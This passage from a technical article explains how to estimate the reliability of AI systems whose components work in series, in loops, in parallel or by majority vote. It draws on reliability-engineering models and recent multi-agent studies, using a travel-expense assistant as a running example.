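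Larger models lasted for more turns but were no less prone to self-conditioning. Models that write out their reasoning before answering didn't show the effect and could do far more in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four additions in one turn, while its reasoning version, R1, managed more than 100, and GPT-5 managed more than 2,100. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may last longer, but the comparison shows that a step's failure rate depends on both the model and how it is run.

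Self-conditioning does not change the reliability of a strict series chain, because the first error already makes the demand fail. The chain's reliability depends only on each step's accuracy when all the earlier steps were right. Suppose a model errs on 1 percent of steps while its record is clean and on 10 percent once the record contains an error. It completes ten steps without a mistake 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent, of the time. If a tester instead measures each step's accuracy across all runs, including those that have already gone wrong, the accuracy falls from 99 percent at the first step to 98.2 percent at the tenth. Multiplying those ten figures gives 87 percent, which underestimates the chain's reliability.

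Unlike self-conditioning, the decline in accuracy that comes with length also affects runs without errors, so it lowers the chain's reliability. Self-conditioning is harmful in tasks that can tolerate an error, such as writing a long report that readers can still use with one wrong figure but not with twenty. It also makes recovery harder, because the model becomes less accurate just when it needs to correct its mistake.

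### Failures between components

Sinha and colleagues also tested the lookup and the addition separately. The models were much more accurate at either operation alone than at the two combined. Any two-step chain is less accurate than either step alone, but testing components separately can also miss failures that occur only when they are joined.

In the travel assistant, for example, the model might read an expense report from a German office that gives the total as "12.500" dollars, which means 12,500 in German notation. The model copies the figure unchanged. The currency converter, which treats a full stop as a decimal point, correctly converts $12.50. Both components would pass their own tests, but the handoff between them gives the employee an answer that is wrong by a factor of a thousand.

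Handoff failures can make a chain less reliable than any figure calculated from its components' scores. Four components at 0.99 have a product of 0.961, and the lower limit, which allows for the worst possible dependence between them, is 0.96. If each of the three handoffs works 98 percent of the time, independently of everything else, the chain's reliability is 0.961 × 0.98³, or about 0.90. The lower limit is valid on the assumption that a correct output from one component is a correct input for the next.

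Software engineers recognised this problem long before language models. *Software Reliability Model for Modular Program Structure* (1979) describes a program in which both the modules and the transfers of control between them can fail. A team can do the same for an AI system by treating each handoff as another component with its own score. To measure that score, the team has to run the neighbouring components together, because testing them separately missed the failure.

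Other errors don't affect the final output. If the retriever fetches the wrong version of the expense report but both versions contain the same total, the employee still gets the right figure even though the retriever failed. If the retriever fetches the wrong version on 5 percent of demands, and the total is the same in one fifth of those cases, the rest of the chain receives the right total 96 percent of the time. The weakest-link score is no longer an upper limit on the reliability of such a system, because the system can succeed even when its weakest component fails.

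Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that evaluators should directly study how components interact. Components can amplify, dampen or cancel out one another's effects, so testing each in isolation gives an incomplete picture. In their main example, an employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed" to a company's mental health chatbot. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside service classifies the combined text as a crisis, a language model writes a response suited to a crisis, and a passing moment of stress leads to a formal report. The classification is not absurd given those messages, and removing the database might have prevented the report just as effectively as improving the classifier.

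They add that different companies often run the different components and that none of them can see the whole chain. Testing only the finished application avoids that problem but doesn't reveal where a fault came from. Their argument is conceptual, so it doesn't establish whether interactions make AI systems less reliable on balance than their component scores imply, or how often errors grow rather than vanish. A team can check this for its own system by comparing the product of its component scores with the whole system's success rate on the same demands. If the whole system does worse than the lower limit, some failures must lie outside the components as tested.

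### Loops and branches

The 95 percent argument also assumes a fixed list of steps. Real agents repeat some steps and skip others, depending on what they find. Cheung (1980), in *A User-Oriented Software Reliability Model*, addressed the same kind of variation in ordinary software. He observed that a program with known errors can still serve its users reliably if their requests don't involve the defective parts. Reliability therefore depends on how reliable each component is and how often users' requests involve it.

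A weak component may do little harm if most demands skip it. Suppose only 5 percent of the travel assistant's demands involve a foreign currency, and the converter handles 60 percent of those correctly. If the other components were perfect, the assistant would work on 98 percent of demands. The weakest-link score of 0.60 would limit the assistant's reliability only on demands that use the converter.

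Repeated steps have the opposite effect. Wang, Pan and Chen, in *Architecture-Based Software Reliability Modeling*, set out Cheung's method for combining the two. Each component i has a reliability Rᵢ, and when it has finished, it passes control to component j with probability Pᵢⱼ. One writes the products into a table M:

M(i, j) = Rᵢ × Pᵢⱼ

Each entry is the probability that component i works and that j comes next. If the task starts at component 1 and ends at component k, the system's reliability is

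R = [(I − M)⁻¹](1, k) × Rₖ

Here I is the identity matrix, and the first factor is the entry in row 1 and column k of the inverse. The inverse adds up the probabilities of all possible routes through the system, including those that go round a loop any number of times. A plain chain has only one route, so the formula reduces to the product rule.

A small system can be solved without matrices. Suppose a retriever with a reliability of 0.95 passes documents to a model with a reliability of 0.90. After reading a document, the model asks for another search 30 percent of the time, and otherwise it passes its answer to a formatter with a reliability of 0.99. Let x be the probability that a demand succeeds, counted from the moment it reaches the retriever. Both the retriever and the model have to work, after which the demand is either back at the retriever or on its way to the formatter:

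x = 0.95 × 0.90 × (0.30x + 0.70 × 0.99)

The solution is x = 0.797. Multiplying the three components' scores would give 0.846, because it counts each component only once. If nothing failed, a demand would pass through the retriever and the model 1.43 times on average (1/0.70), and these extra visits account for the difference.

Cheung's method drops the assumption that every component runs exactly once, but it still assumes that a component is equally reliable every time it runs and that the next step depends only on the current component. Wang and colleagues point out that the original version can't represent components that run at the same time, backups that take over from a failed component, or a component that calls others several times while running only once. They extend the method to cover these cases.

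Tran-Truong and Le apply the same mathematics to language-model agents. They start from an agent's logs rather than a list of components, and sort the steps into types such as planning, calling a tool, retrying and interpreting an error message. They then count how often each type leads to another, to success or to failure. A failed tool call that leads to a retry counts as another transition, so a mistake ends the run only if the agent doesn't recover from it. From these counts they can calculate the chance of success within a given number of steps, and estimate roughly how a local change, such as adding a fallback search tool, would affect the whole system.

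They also check whether the next step depends only on the current one. One test measures whether including the previous step improves predictions of the next, and another compares the predicted and observed times to success. In simulations where the next step did depend on the previous one, the first test detected the problem every time and the timing test missed it every time. Self-conditioning would cause this kind of dependence. A team could allow for it by splitting each type of step in two, one for runs with no errors so far and one for runs that already contain an error.

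The method's predictions came within about five percentage points of the success curves on data held back for testing. But all of those runs were simulated, so the result doesn't establish that real agents behave this way.

### Strengthening one component

In a series chain of independent components, the weakest one usually offers the most room for improvement. In *Weak-Link Optimization for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Collaboration*, Bian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried strengthening the weak agents in a chain of four that collect information, interpret the problem, plan the reasoning and solve it. All four used the same language model, GPT-4o. The researchers used an optimisation program to rank the agents for each type of task, and gave the low-ranked ones more attempts. A judging agent then picked each agent's best result and passed it on.

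They compared their method, which they call WORC, with simpler ways of distributing the extra attempts:

| Extra attempts | Average score on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 77.4% |
| One for each agent | 80.0% |
| Two for each of the two lowest-ranked agents | 80.9% |
| More for the agents with lower weights (WORC) | 82.2% |

Extra attempts alone could account for more than half of WORC's 4.8-point gain, since spreading them evenly adds 2.6 points. Comparing the second and third rows gives the cleanest test of the weak-link idea, because both use four extra attempts. Concentrating those attempts on the two lowest-ranked agents adds 0.9 points over spreading them evenly, a small effect in the direction the product rule predicts. The comparison shows that an uneven allocation can beat an even one, but none of the allocations tested favours the strongest agent.

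The lowest-ranked agent also may not be the least reliable one. Bian and colleagues interpret an agent's weight as its marginal contribution, or how much the system's accuracy would change if that agent were given slightly more weight. An agent could therefore have a low weight because it often fails or because its output makes little difference to the final answer. Extra attempts help in the first case but are mostly wasted in the second.

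Improving a component can even make the system worse. This can't happen in a series chain if everything else stays the same, because the product rises whenever one factor rises. But replacing a component often changes how the others are used. Suppose the team with the retriever, model and formatter installs a new model whose reliability is 0.92 instead of 0.90. The new model is also more cautious and asks for another search 60 percent of the time instead of 30. The calculation becomes

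x = 0.95 × 0.92 × (0.60x + 0.40 × 0.99)

and the system's reliability falls from 0.797 to 0.728. The better model sends each demand through the loop more often, and each pass is another opportunity to fail. If the additional searches raised the accuracy of the answers enough, the exchange could still pay off, but the model's own score wouldn't reveal whether it does.

Improving one component can also break its handoff to the next. Suppose a quarter of the firm's expense reports give amounts in thousands. The old model copies the printed figure, and the formatter checks the report's heading and multiplies by a thousand where necessary. The new model reads the heading itself and returns the full amount, which raises its score on a standard extraction test from 0.80 to 0.90. The formatter still multiplies, so every answer from those reports is a thousand times too large. If the remaining components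 are perfect and the model is equally accurate on both kinds of report, the assistant's reliability drops from 0.80 to 0.675, even though the weakest-link score, the average and the product all go up.

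## How reliable is a system whose components work in parallel and are then reconciled?

A parallel system fails only on the demands where every component fails. Suppose the developer of the travel assistant adds a second language model, so two models read each expense report. One extracts the right total from 90 percent of reports and the other from 60 percent. If they fail independently, both fail on 4 percent of reports (0.10 × 0.40), and at least one extracts the right total from the other 96 percent.

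For any number of independent components, the calculation is the product rule applied to failures:

Parallel reliability = 1 − (1 − R₁) × (1 − R₂) × … × (1 − Rₙ)

For this pair, the weakest-link score of 0.60 and the average of 0.75 are both much too low, and even the better model's own score of 0.90 is too low. A parallel system is at least as reliable as its best component, however the failures depend on each other, because it works on every demand that component handles. By this arithmetic, adding a poor component may not raise the system's reliability much, but it never lowers it.

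### Choosing between two answers

The formula counts a demand as a success if any component has the right answer, but the employee gets only one figure in her spreadsheet. If one model reads the total as $12,500 and the other as $15,200, something has to choose between them. Reconciliation means merging several components' answers to the same demand into one, and the component that does this is called a selector.

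In hardware, the selector can often be simple because many broken parts stop working altogether. For example, a control circuit can detect that a generator has no output and switch to the spare. But a wrong total from a language model looks like any other total. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, measured a similar difference by disrupting the messages between AI agents. They called a failure silent if the work carried on without an immediate sign of trouble. None of the failures was silent when a message carrying evidence never arrived, but 76 percent were when the message arrived with part of its content missing.

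The travel assistant's two models are both right on 54 percent of reports and both wrong on 4 percent. On 36 percent only the better model is right, and on 6 percent only the weaker one is. The selector decides what happens on those 42 percent of reports:

| What the selector does when the models disagree | Reliability of the system |
|---|---|
| Always recognises the right answer | 0.96 |
| Always takes the better model's answer | 0.90 |
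| Picks at random | 0.75 |
| Always takes the weaker model's answer | 0.60 |

The average score is therefore correct if the selector chooses between the models at random, and the weakest-link score is correct if it always chooses the weaker model. Adding the second model improves reliability only if the selector is right more often than the better model, which is right in 36 of the 42 cases, or 86 percent. A selector that chooses correctly in 80 percent of them gives a reliability of 0.876, which is lower than that of the better model alone.

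The selector can also fail, and because every answer passes through it, it is in series with the group of models. Suppose it always recognises the right answer when it works, but garbles the output on 3 percent of demands, independently of the models. The system's reliability is then 0.97 × 0.96, or 0.93. If it garbles 7 percent, the system's reliability falls to 0.89, which is lower than that of the better model alone. Adding more models can't make the system more reliable than the selector. The retriever is also in series with the group, because both models read whatever report it fetches.

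*Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) describes the usual ways to select among several solutions to a maths problem. The system can take the answer that most solutions reach, or it can take the solution that a separate verifier scores highest. It can also add up the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer and choose the answer with the highest total. Only the first method doesn't require judging the quality of the solutions.

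### Majority voting

Suppose three independent components, each with reliability p, vote on an answer. All three are right with probability p³. Exactly two are right with probability 3p²(1 − p), since any of the three may be the one that is wrong. The majority is right in both cases, so

Two-out-of-three reliability = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

If three independent components each have a reliability of 0.9, a majority vote among them has a reliability of 0.972, which cuts the expected failures in 1,000 demands from 100 to 28. If each has a reliability of 0.4, the vote's reliability is 0.352, which is worse than a single component's. Weakest-link and average scoring give 0.9 and 0.4 for these systems, so they underestimate the first and overestimate the second.

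Adding voters makes the vote more accurate if each voter is right more than half of the time, and less accurate if each is right less than half. Five voters with accuracy 0.9 reach 0.991 together, while five with accuracy 0.4 fall to 0.317. *Voting with Random Classifiers (VORACE)* (2019) gives a proof that, as the number of independent voters grows, the vote's accuracy approaches one in the first case and zero in the second. The result goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's work on juries in 1785.

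The threshold of one half applies when there are only two possible answers, or when wrong voters always agree with each other. But two models that misread an expense report may well misread it differently. If three voters each have a reliability of 0.4 and never make the same mistake, the vote is a three-way tie whenever only one of them is right. Breaking the tie at random gives the right answer a third of the time, which raises the vote's reliability from 0.352 to 0.496. With many voters, the most popular answer will almost certainly be right, provided that the right answer is more likely than any single wrong one.

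Voters that are right more than half the time overall can also be usually wrong on one kind of case. Suppose several models screen expense claims, half of them fraudulent, and each model flags 40 percent of the fraudulent claims and 10 percent of the honest ones. Each model is right 65 percent of the time. A majority vote of three independent models is right on 35.2 percent of the fraudulent claims and 97.2 percent of the honest ones, or 66 percent overall. With seven models, the vote is right on 64 percent. As more models join, its accuracy falls toward 50 percent, because the majority ends up passing every claim. Zhu (2013), in *When is the majority-vote classifier beneficial?*, showed that a large vote can help only if the voters on average detect at least half of the cases they are looking for and raise false alarms on at most half of the others.

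### Votes that do worse than their members

When voters differ in quality, the vote can be worse than its best member. Take independent components of 0.99, 0.70 and 0.70. The two weaker ones are both wrong on 9 percent of demands, and on nearly all of those they outvote a best component that has the right answer. For reliabilities a, b and c, the probability that at least two are right is

ab + ac + bc − 2abc

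The vote's reliability is 0.906 for the three components. Out of 1,000 demands, the vote fails on 94 and the best component alone fails on 10. The weakest-link score of 0.70 and the average of 0.80 both underestimate the vote's reliability, and neither shows a developer that she has spent three times as much on a system less reliable than its best component.

A two-out-of-three vote is more reliable than its best component only if the other two components' odds of being right, multiplied together, exceed the best component's odds. A component's odds are its reliability divided by its failure probability, which is 99 for a reliability of 0.99 and 2.33 for 0.70. With one component at 0.99 and two at 0.70, the product is 2.33 × 2.33 = 5.4, far below 99. Two components at 0.90 would still give only 9 × 9 = 81, so each would need a reliability of about 0.91.

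The weakest-link score is not a safe lower limit for a vote, because a vote can be less reliable than its weakest component if the components' failures overlap in certain ways. Suppose components A, B and C each handle 80 percent of demands correctly. Out of 1,000 demands, A and B both fail on 100, A and C on another 100, and B and C on 100 more. Each component fails 200 times, but the vote fails 300 times, so its reliability is 0.70. If the components failed independently, the vote's reliability would be 0.896.

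This pattern is the worst possible one for the vote because failures always come in pairs, and two are enough to lose a demand. If all three components failed on the same 200 demands instead, the vote's reliability would be 0.80. A series chain of A, B and C would also have a reliability of 0.70, so the vote gains nothing over requiring all three to be right. According to *Using a Classifier Ensemble for Proactive Quality Monitoring and Control* (2018), Kuncheva and colleagues showed in 2003 that a majority vote can lower accuracy when the voters are not independent.

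### A vote on chemical hazard statements

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) compared the calculated reliability of a vote with its measured results in *More Agents, More Reliable?*. Their system looks up a chemical's hazards. One agent finds the substance's page on the European Chemicals Agency website, another captures the page as images, and a third reads the images and lists the hazard statements, which are standard codes such as H225 for a highly flammable liquid. The researchers gave the third agent's job to three models at once. A voter then kept each code that at least two models had reported. An answer counted as correct only if the whole list matched the agency's.

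They tested nine substances, including acetone, nicotine and paracetamol, and ran each model ten times per substance. All three models read the same saved pages, so the test does not cover errors in finding the page, which a vote among the models could not have corrected. The researchers excluded three calls to Gemini that got no response.

| | Failed runs | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
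| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 | 0.05–3.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 of 87 | 8.2–12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 90 | 33.9–37.7% |
| Vote, calculated from the three models | | 3.6–6.2% |
| Vote, measured from its own answers | 1 of 90 | 1.2–5.0% |

Each range runs from the lowest to the highest failure probability the researchers estimated under many different starting assumptions, so it is not an ordinary margin of error. All the failures occurred on substances with more than one hazard statement, which the researchers assumed would make up 80 percent of real demands.

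The vote corrected 36 of the 37 failures by individual models. Its 99 percent success rate is far above the weakest-link score of 0.67 and the average score of 0.86. But GPT-5-mini made no mistakes, so the vote protected the system against its weaker models without improving on the best one. Voting would have helped a developer a lot if they didn't know which model was best and might have chosen Qwen, but a developer who knew to choose GPT-5-mini would have gained nothing from the other two.

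The calculated range overlaps the measured one but is more pessimistic. If Gemini and Qwen failed independently, they would be expected to fail together on about three runs, but they never did. Tunctürk and colleagues treat this as weak evidence about dependence because all of Gemini's failures came from one substance and all of Qwen's came from three others. If those substances were picked at random from the seven, the probability of no overlap would be four in seven.

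The calculation also made the conservative assumption that the vote fails whenever two models fail. If one model omits one code and another omits a different code, each code still gets two votes and the final list is right. Voting on the parts of an answer can therefore succeed where voting on whole answers would fail, although this never happened in the test.

The vote failed only once, in a case the calculation had left out. On one run for acetone, the call to Gemini was lost and Qwen omitted a code. The vote required both remaining models to agree, so Qwen's omission removed the code from the list. A two-out-of-three vote that loses a voter but still requires two votes becomes a series system. For independent voters with a reliability of 0.9 each, this lowers the system's reliability from 0.972 to 0.81.

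The main calculation assumed that the voter fails on one demand in a thousand. With a voter failure rate of 5 percent, the system's failure probability rose to between 8.3 and 10.8 percent, which removed most of its advantage over Gemini alone. At 10 percent, the vote was worse than Gemini. Changing the share of failures that the models have in common had a much smaller effect. All these voter failure rates are assumptions, since nobody measured the real one. A voter that only counts matching codes should rarely fail, but one that uses another language model to merge free-text answers could plausibly fail at the higher rates.

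Nine substances are a small sample, and asking the same question ten times doesn't produce ten independent demands. When the researchers counted substances instead of runs, the estimated failure probability was 0.4 to 34 percent for GPT-5-mini and 5 to 41 percent for the vote, ranges too wide to show which is better. They conclude that adding agents makes a reliability claim easier to defend but doesn't necessarily make the system more reliable. They advise developers to compare a vote with the best single model rather than the average one, and to test the voter like any other component, including what it does when a model is unavailable.

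### Voting at every step

In a task with many steps, the timing of the votes matters a great deal. Ten independent steps at 95 percent succeed together 60 percent of the time. If three agents each complete all ten steps and then vote on the result, the two-out-of-three formula gives 65 percent. If they vote after every step instead, each step succeeds 99.3 percent of the time and the whole task 93 percent of the time. Both plans use thirty calls. The second is better because a mistake spoils only one vote on one step, while under the first plan it ruins an agent's entire run. Real agents may gain even more from early correction. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that agents' first errors tend to come early in a run and that their accuracy per step never recovers.

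*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) takes this idea to an extreme with a system called MAKER. Its task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. MAKER called a language model separately for each move and chose each move by vote.

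Instead of a fixed number of votes, MAKER samples answers until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. To see how well this works, suppose that the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong answer. Any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead has a mirror image that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The two sequences differ only in that k right votes have become k wrong ones, so the first is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the second. The same ratio holds for every such pair of sequences, and therefore

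Probability that the right answer wins = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p at 0.9 and a required lead of three, the right answer wins 99.86 percent of the time, using 3.7 votes on average. Always taking five votes would give 99.1 percent. The lead rule is more efficient because it takes extra votes only on the steps where the answers disagree.

Over a million steps, a small increase in the required lead can decide whether the model finishes without an error. At 99.9 percent accuracy per step and without voting, the model would make about a thousand errors. Requiring a lead of two votes would give it a 35 percent chance of a perfect solution, and a lead of three would give it a 99.9 percent chance. The lead needed grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even much longer tasks need only slightly more votes per step.

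Meyerson and colleagues estimated the accuracy of several models on a sample of moves and projected the cost of a full run with each. The open model gpt-oss-20B had the lowest projected cost, but they chose GPT-4.1-mini, the cheapest proprietary model, because its online service was more reliable. With the required lead set to three votes, the system solved the entire puzzle without an error. Most steps needed little more than the minimum number of votes, but one took 18 rounds.

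The steps have to be small because votes on long answers rarely match. A model that is 99.9 percent accurate per move gets a sequence of 1,000 moves entirely right 37 percent of the time, and a sequence of 10,000 moves about once in 22,000 attempts. MAKER would need an enormous number of samples before any complete answer was three votes ahead. Small steps also let each call start from only the current position of the disks, without the record of earlier moves, which can cause errors.

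The answers also have to be easy to compare. The prompt specified the strategy, so each position had exactly one correct next move, and a program could check whether two answers were identical. Because the researchers knew the correct moves, they could measure the model's accuracy before paying for the full run. Most office tasks don't have a single correct answer that is known in advance. Two good summaries of a contract will differ in wording, and a model used to check whether they mean the same thing is another component that can fail.

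Voting at each step still depends on the samples making different mistakes. In two separate runs on the same 10,000 moves, GPT-4.1-mini got no move wrong in both runs. During the full task, however, the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would have been if their errors were independent. Meyerson and colleagues reduced this overlap by discarding answers that were very long or badly formatted, on the theory that a confused model is prone to both these flaws and wrong answers.

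Step-by-step voting worked less well when *LEAD* (2026) applied it to Checkers Jumping, where a few steps are much harder than the rest. On those steps the model kept giving the same wrong answer, and adding more votes didn't help. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) classifies this method as redundancy through random sampling. The method is inherently limited because asking the same model again can remove only errors that vary from one sample to the next. If a wrong answer is more likely than the right one on some step, a stricter voting rule makes that step more likely to fail. Even one such step makes the whole task fail more than half of the time, however well voting works on the others.

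### Comparing arrangements of agents

Many systems with several agents divide up the work instead of having each agent answer the same question. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared five arrangements on six benchmarks covering tasks such as financial analysis, web browsing and software repair. It used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave every arrangement the same tools and overall computing budget.

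| Arrangement | How the agents' work comes together | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 46.6% |
| Independent | A program joins the agents' outputs end to end | 37.0% |
| Centralised | A coordinating agent assigns the work and checks it | 46.3% |
| Decentralised | The agents debate until they agree | 47.7% |
| Hybrid | A coordinator, plus some direct exchange between agents | 45.2% |

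The independent agents worked side by side, but nothing compared their answers or held a vote, so the final output could contain every agent's mistakes. This means they were not a parallel system in the engineering sense. Their low score is what one would expect from redundant agents with no mechanism for choosing among their answers. The arrangements that did reconcile their agents' work scored about the same as a single agent.

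The same experiments are the source of the claim that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centrally coordinated agents 4.4 times. Kim and colleagues used these figures to estimate, from the agents' logs, the extra computing work caused by coordination failures. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) repeats both figures alongside a definition of error amplification as the system's failure probability divided by a single agent's. Under that definition, neither figure could exceed 1.9, because a single agent failed on 53 percent of the tasks. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of failure rates at about 1.1 to 1.3. The averages in the table give 1.18 for independent agents and 1.01 for centrally coordinated ones.

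Averages over six benchmarks also hide large differences between tasks. On financial analysis, central coordination raised the success rate from 35 to 63 percent. One agent could read regulatory news while another searched company filings, and the coordinator combined what they found. On a planning benchmark based on the game Minecraft, every arrangement with several agents did worse than a single agent. The single agent succeeded on 57 percent of tasks, and independent agents on only 17 percent. Each move depends on the previous one, so splitting the work used up the budget on messages. Adding agents also tended to lower performance wherever a single agent already succeeded on more than about 45 percent of tasks. This finding held up best in the researchers' statistical checks.

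Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent in each system unreliable. They tested six existing systems on writing code, solving maths problems, translating and judging texts, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Performance dropped by 23.7 percent in linear systems, where each agent passes its work to the next, by 10.5 percent in flat systems, where the agents talk to one another as equals, and by 5.5 percent in hierarchical systems, where one agent stands above the others. Huang and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to the higher-level agent, which acts as a selector because it receives several versions of the same answer and can reject a bad one. The comparison is rough because each structure is represented by only two systems, which also differ in other ways.

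In some of these systems, the planted errors raised the score. An obvious mistake in a program could prompt another agent to request corrections, and the rewrite sometimes also fixed an older, unnoticed mistake. The formulas for series, parallel and voting systems don't allow for this, because in all of them an additional failure can never improve reliability.

Zhou and colleagues' results seem to contradict Huang's ranking because the two groups use the same terms for different arrangements. When Zhou's group disrupted messages in three arrangements, the flat one still completed 53 percent of its tasks, while the sequential and hierarchical ones each completed about 3 percent. Their hierarchical system has one supervisor and one worker, so there is only one version of the evidence and one route it can take. Their flat system is a chain with an extra link that sends the worker's evidence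 directly to the agent that makes the final decision, bypassing the verifier. In both studies, the most robust arrangement was the one where the deciding agent could get the information it needed from more than one place.

The extra link protected only the part of the chain it duplicated. When the worker's evidence was lost on its way to the verifier, the flat system succeeded about 66 percentage points more often than the other two. When the fault affected an earlier message, such as the request to the worker, the difference was less than one point, because there was no evidence for the second route to carry. Switching to the flat arrangement rescued 19 to 27 percent of failed runs, while switching to a different model rescued at most 4.5 percent.

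A real system would probably gain less than this. The researchers disrupted one route at a time and always left the direct link intact, but a network fault or an overloaded server could disrupt a route and the direct link together. They also tried recovering lost evidence from elsewhere in the workflow. This worked as long as one route was undamaged, but failed when the same fault affected all of them.

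## How much of the gain is lost when components fail together?

A common-cause failure occurs when several components fail on the same demand for a shared reason, such as a fault that disrupts both a message route and its backup. This overlap does not make a series chain less reliable, but it removes part of the reliability that a backup adds.

Engineers often estimate the loss with the beta-factor model. It assigns a fraction β of each component's failures to a cause that strikes all the components together, and treats the remaining failures as independent. For two components that each have a failure probability of q,

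P(both fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)²

Suppose the travel assistant now has two better models, each of which misreads 5 percent of expense reports. If they fail independently, both misread the same report 0.25 percent of the time. If a fifth of their failures have a shared cause, such as a smudged scan, both misread 1 percent of reports for that reason. Their other failures coincide by chance on another 0.16 percent, so both fail on about 1.2 percent. Adding the second model then cuts failures to about a quarter, rather than to the twentieth it would achieve if the models failed independently.

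With a perfect selector, this pair has a reliability of 0.988, but the formula for independent components gives 0.9975. The weakest-link and average scores both give 0.95, which would be correct only if the two models failed on exactly the same reports.

The independent formula becomes more misleading as the components get better:

| Failure probability of each component | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, if β = 0.2 | Ratio |
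|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25% | 1.16% | 5 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.21% | 21 |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 201 |

The probability that both models fail independently is proportional to the square of q, each model's failure probability, but the probability of a shared failure is proportional to q itself. With β at 0.2, a fifth of each model's failures are shared, so no backup can reduce failures by more than a factor of five. If two models each fail 5 percent of the time, adding a third would lower the system's failure probability only from 1.16 to 1.01 percent.

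Lundteigen gives typical values of β between 1 and 10 percent for hidden, dangerous failures in industrial safety equipment. Her example is a safety function that needs two of its three sensors, its logic unit and one of its two valves to work. Its failure probability rises from 0.075 percent without shared failures to 0.22 percent with β at 5 percent for the sensors and 10 percent for the valves. The probability roughly triples, although she describes the increase as roughly a doubling. Shared failures of the two valves alone contribute 0.13 percentage points, which is more than the function's total failure probability without shared failures.

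Lundteigen also distinguishes the root cause of a shared failure from the coupling factor, which is the reason one cause affects several components. For the two models, the root cause is the smudge and the coupling factor is that both read the same scan. A developer who can't prevent smudges may still be able to give the second model a different copy of the report.

The basic beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause disables every component, which is often too pessimistic for groups of three or more. Lundteigen describes a refinement that halves β for three components when one working component is enough. The refinement doubles β for a two-out-of-three vote, because any two simultaneous failures make the vote fail.

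### Demands that are hard for everyone

Components can also fail together without any shared defect, simply because some demands are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the consequences for programs that separate programmers write to the same specification. They imagined choosing programs at random from all those that programmers might write. Let θ(x) be the probability that such a program fails on demand x. Two programs chosen independently both fail on that demand with probability θ(x)², and averaging over all demands gives

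P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the prediction for independent failures. The variance is zero only if every demand is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. A low failure rate therefore does not make failures independent.

Suppose 10 percent of demands are hard, with a failure probability of 0.4, and the other 90 percent are easy, with a failure probability of 0.01. Out of 10,000 demands, a component fails on 400 of the hard ones and 90 of the easy ones, or 4.9 percent overall. Two such components both fail on 160 of the hard demands and about one easy demand, or 1.6 percent overall. If their failures were independent across all demands, both would fail on only 0.24 percent (4.9 percent squared).

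The beta-factor model matches this result if β is about 0.3, but the two models differ on the effect of adding a third component. With β at 0.3, all three components fail together on 1.5 percent of demands, because a shared cause strikes them all. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, they all fail on only 0.64 percent, because each additional component still has a 60 percent chance of handling a hard demand. A developer therefore can't tell how much a third component would help just from how often two fail together.

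A majority vote benefits less. In this example, at least two of three components fail on 3.5 percent of demands, compared with 0.7 percent if they were independent and 4.9 percent for a single component. If the failure probability on hard demands were 0.6 instead of 0.4, a single component would fail on 6.9 percent of demands, a vote of three on 6.5 percent and a vote of seven on 7.1 percent. Eckhardt and Lee found the same pattern in one of their examples, where adding versions first helped and then made the system worse than a single version.

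They also calculated how many versions a very reliable system would need. If each program fails on 2 demands in 10,000 and failures are independent, a majority vote of five would fail less than once in a billion demands. With the variation in difficulty that they considered reasonable, reaching that rate would take 17 versions. They had to assume this variation because they had little data to estimate it from.

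### Components built by different methods

Eckhardt and Lee's result applies to components that come from the same process. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to components that come from different ones. If method A finds demand x hard with probability θ_A(x), and method B with probability θ_B(x), then

P(both fail) = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

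A variance can't be negative, but a covariance can. Two methods that struggle with different demands can therefore fail together less often than independent components would. In the example with 10 percent hard demands, the result depends on how many of those demands are hard for both methods:

| Share of method A's hard demands that are also hard for method B | Both fail |
|---|---|
| All of them | 1.61% |
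| Half | 0.85% |
| One in ten, as expected by chance | 0.24% |
| None | 0.09% |

The rate at which both components fail together varies eighteenfold across the rows. The component scores don't reflect this difference, because each component fails on 4.9 percent of demands in every row.

Mixing methods is also a reasonable choice when nobody knows which one is better. Since (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative, θ_A × θ_B is at most the average of θ_A² and θ_B². The two components of a mixed pair therefore fail together no more often than the average for an all-A pair and an all-B pair. A mixed pair can still do worse than the better of those two pairs, for instance if method B is poor at everything.

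### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and a voter takes the majority output. The case for this method relied on the programs failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption directly.

Knight and Leveson had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine write 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other and accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million new cases and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

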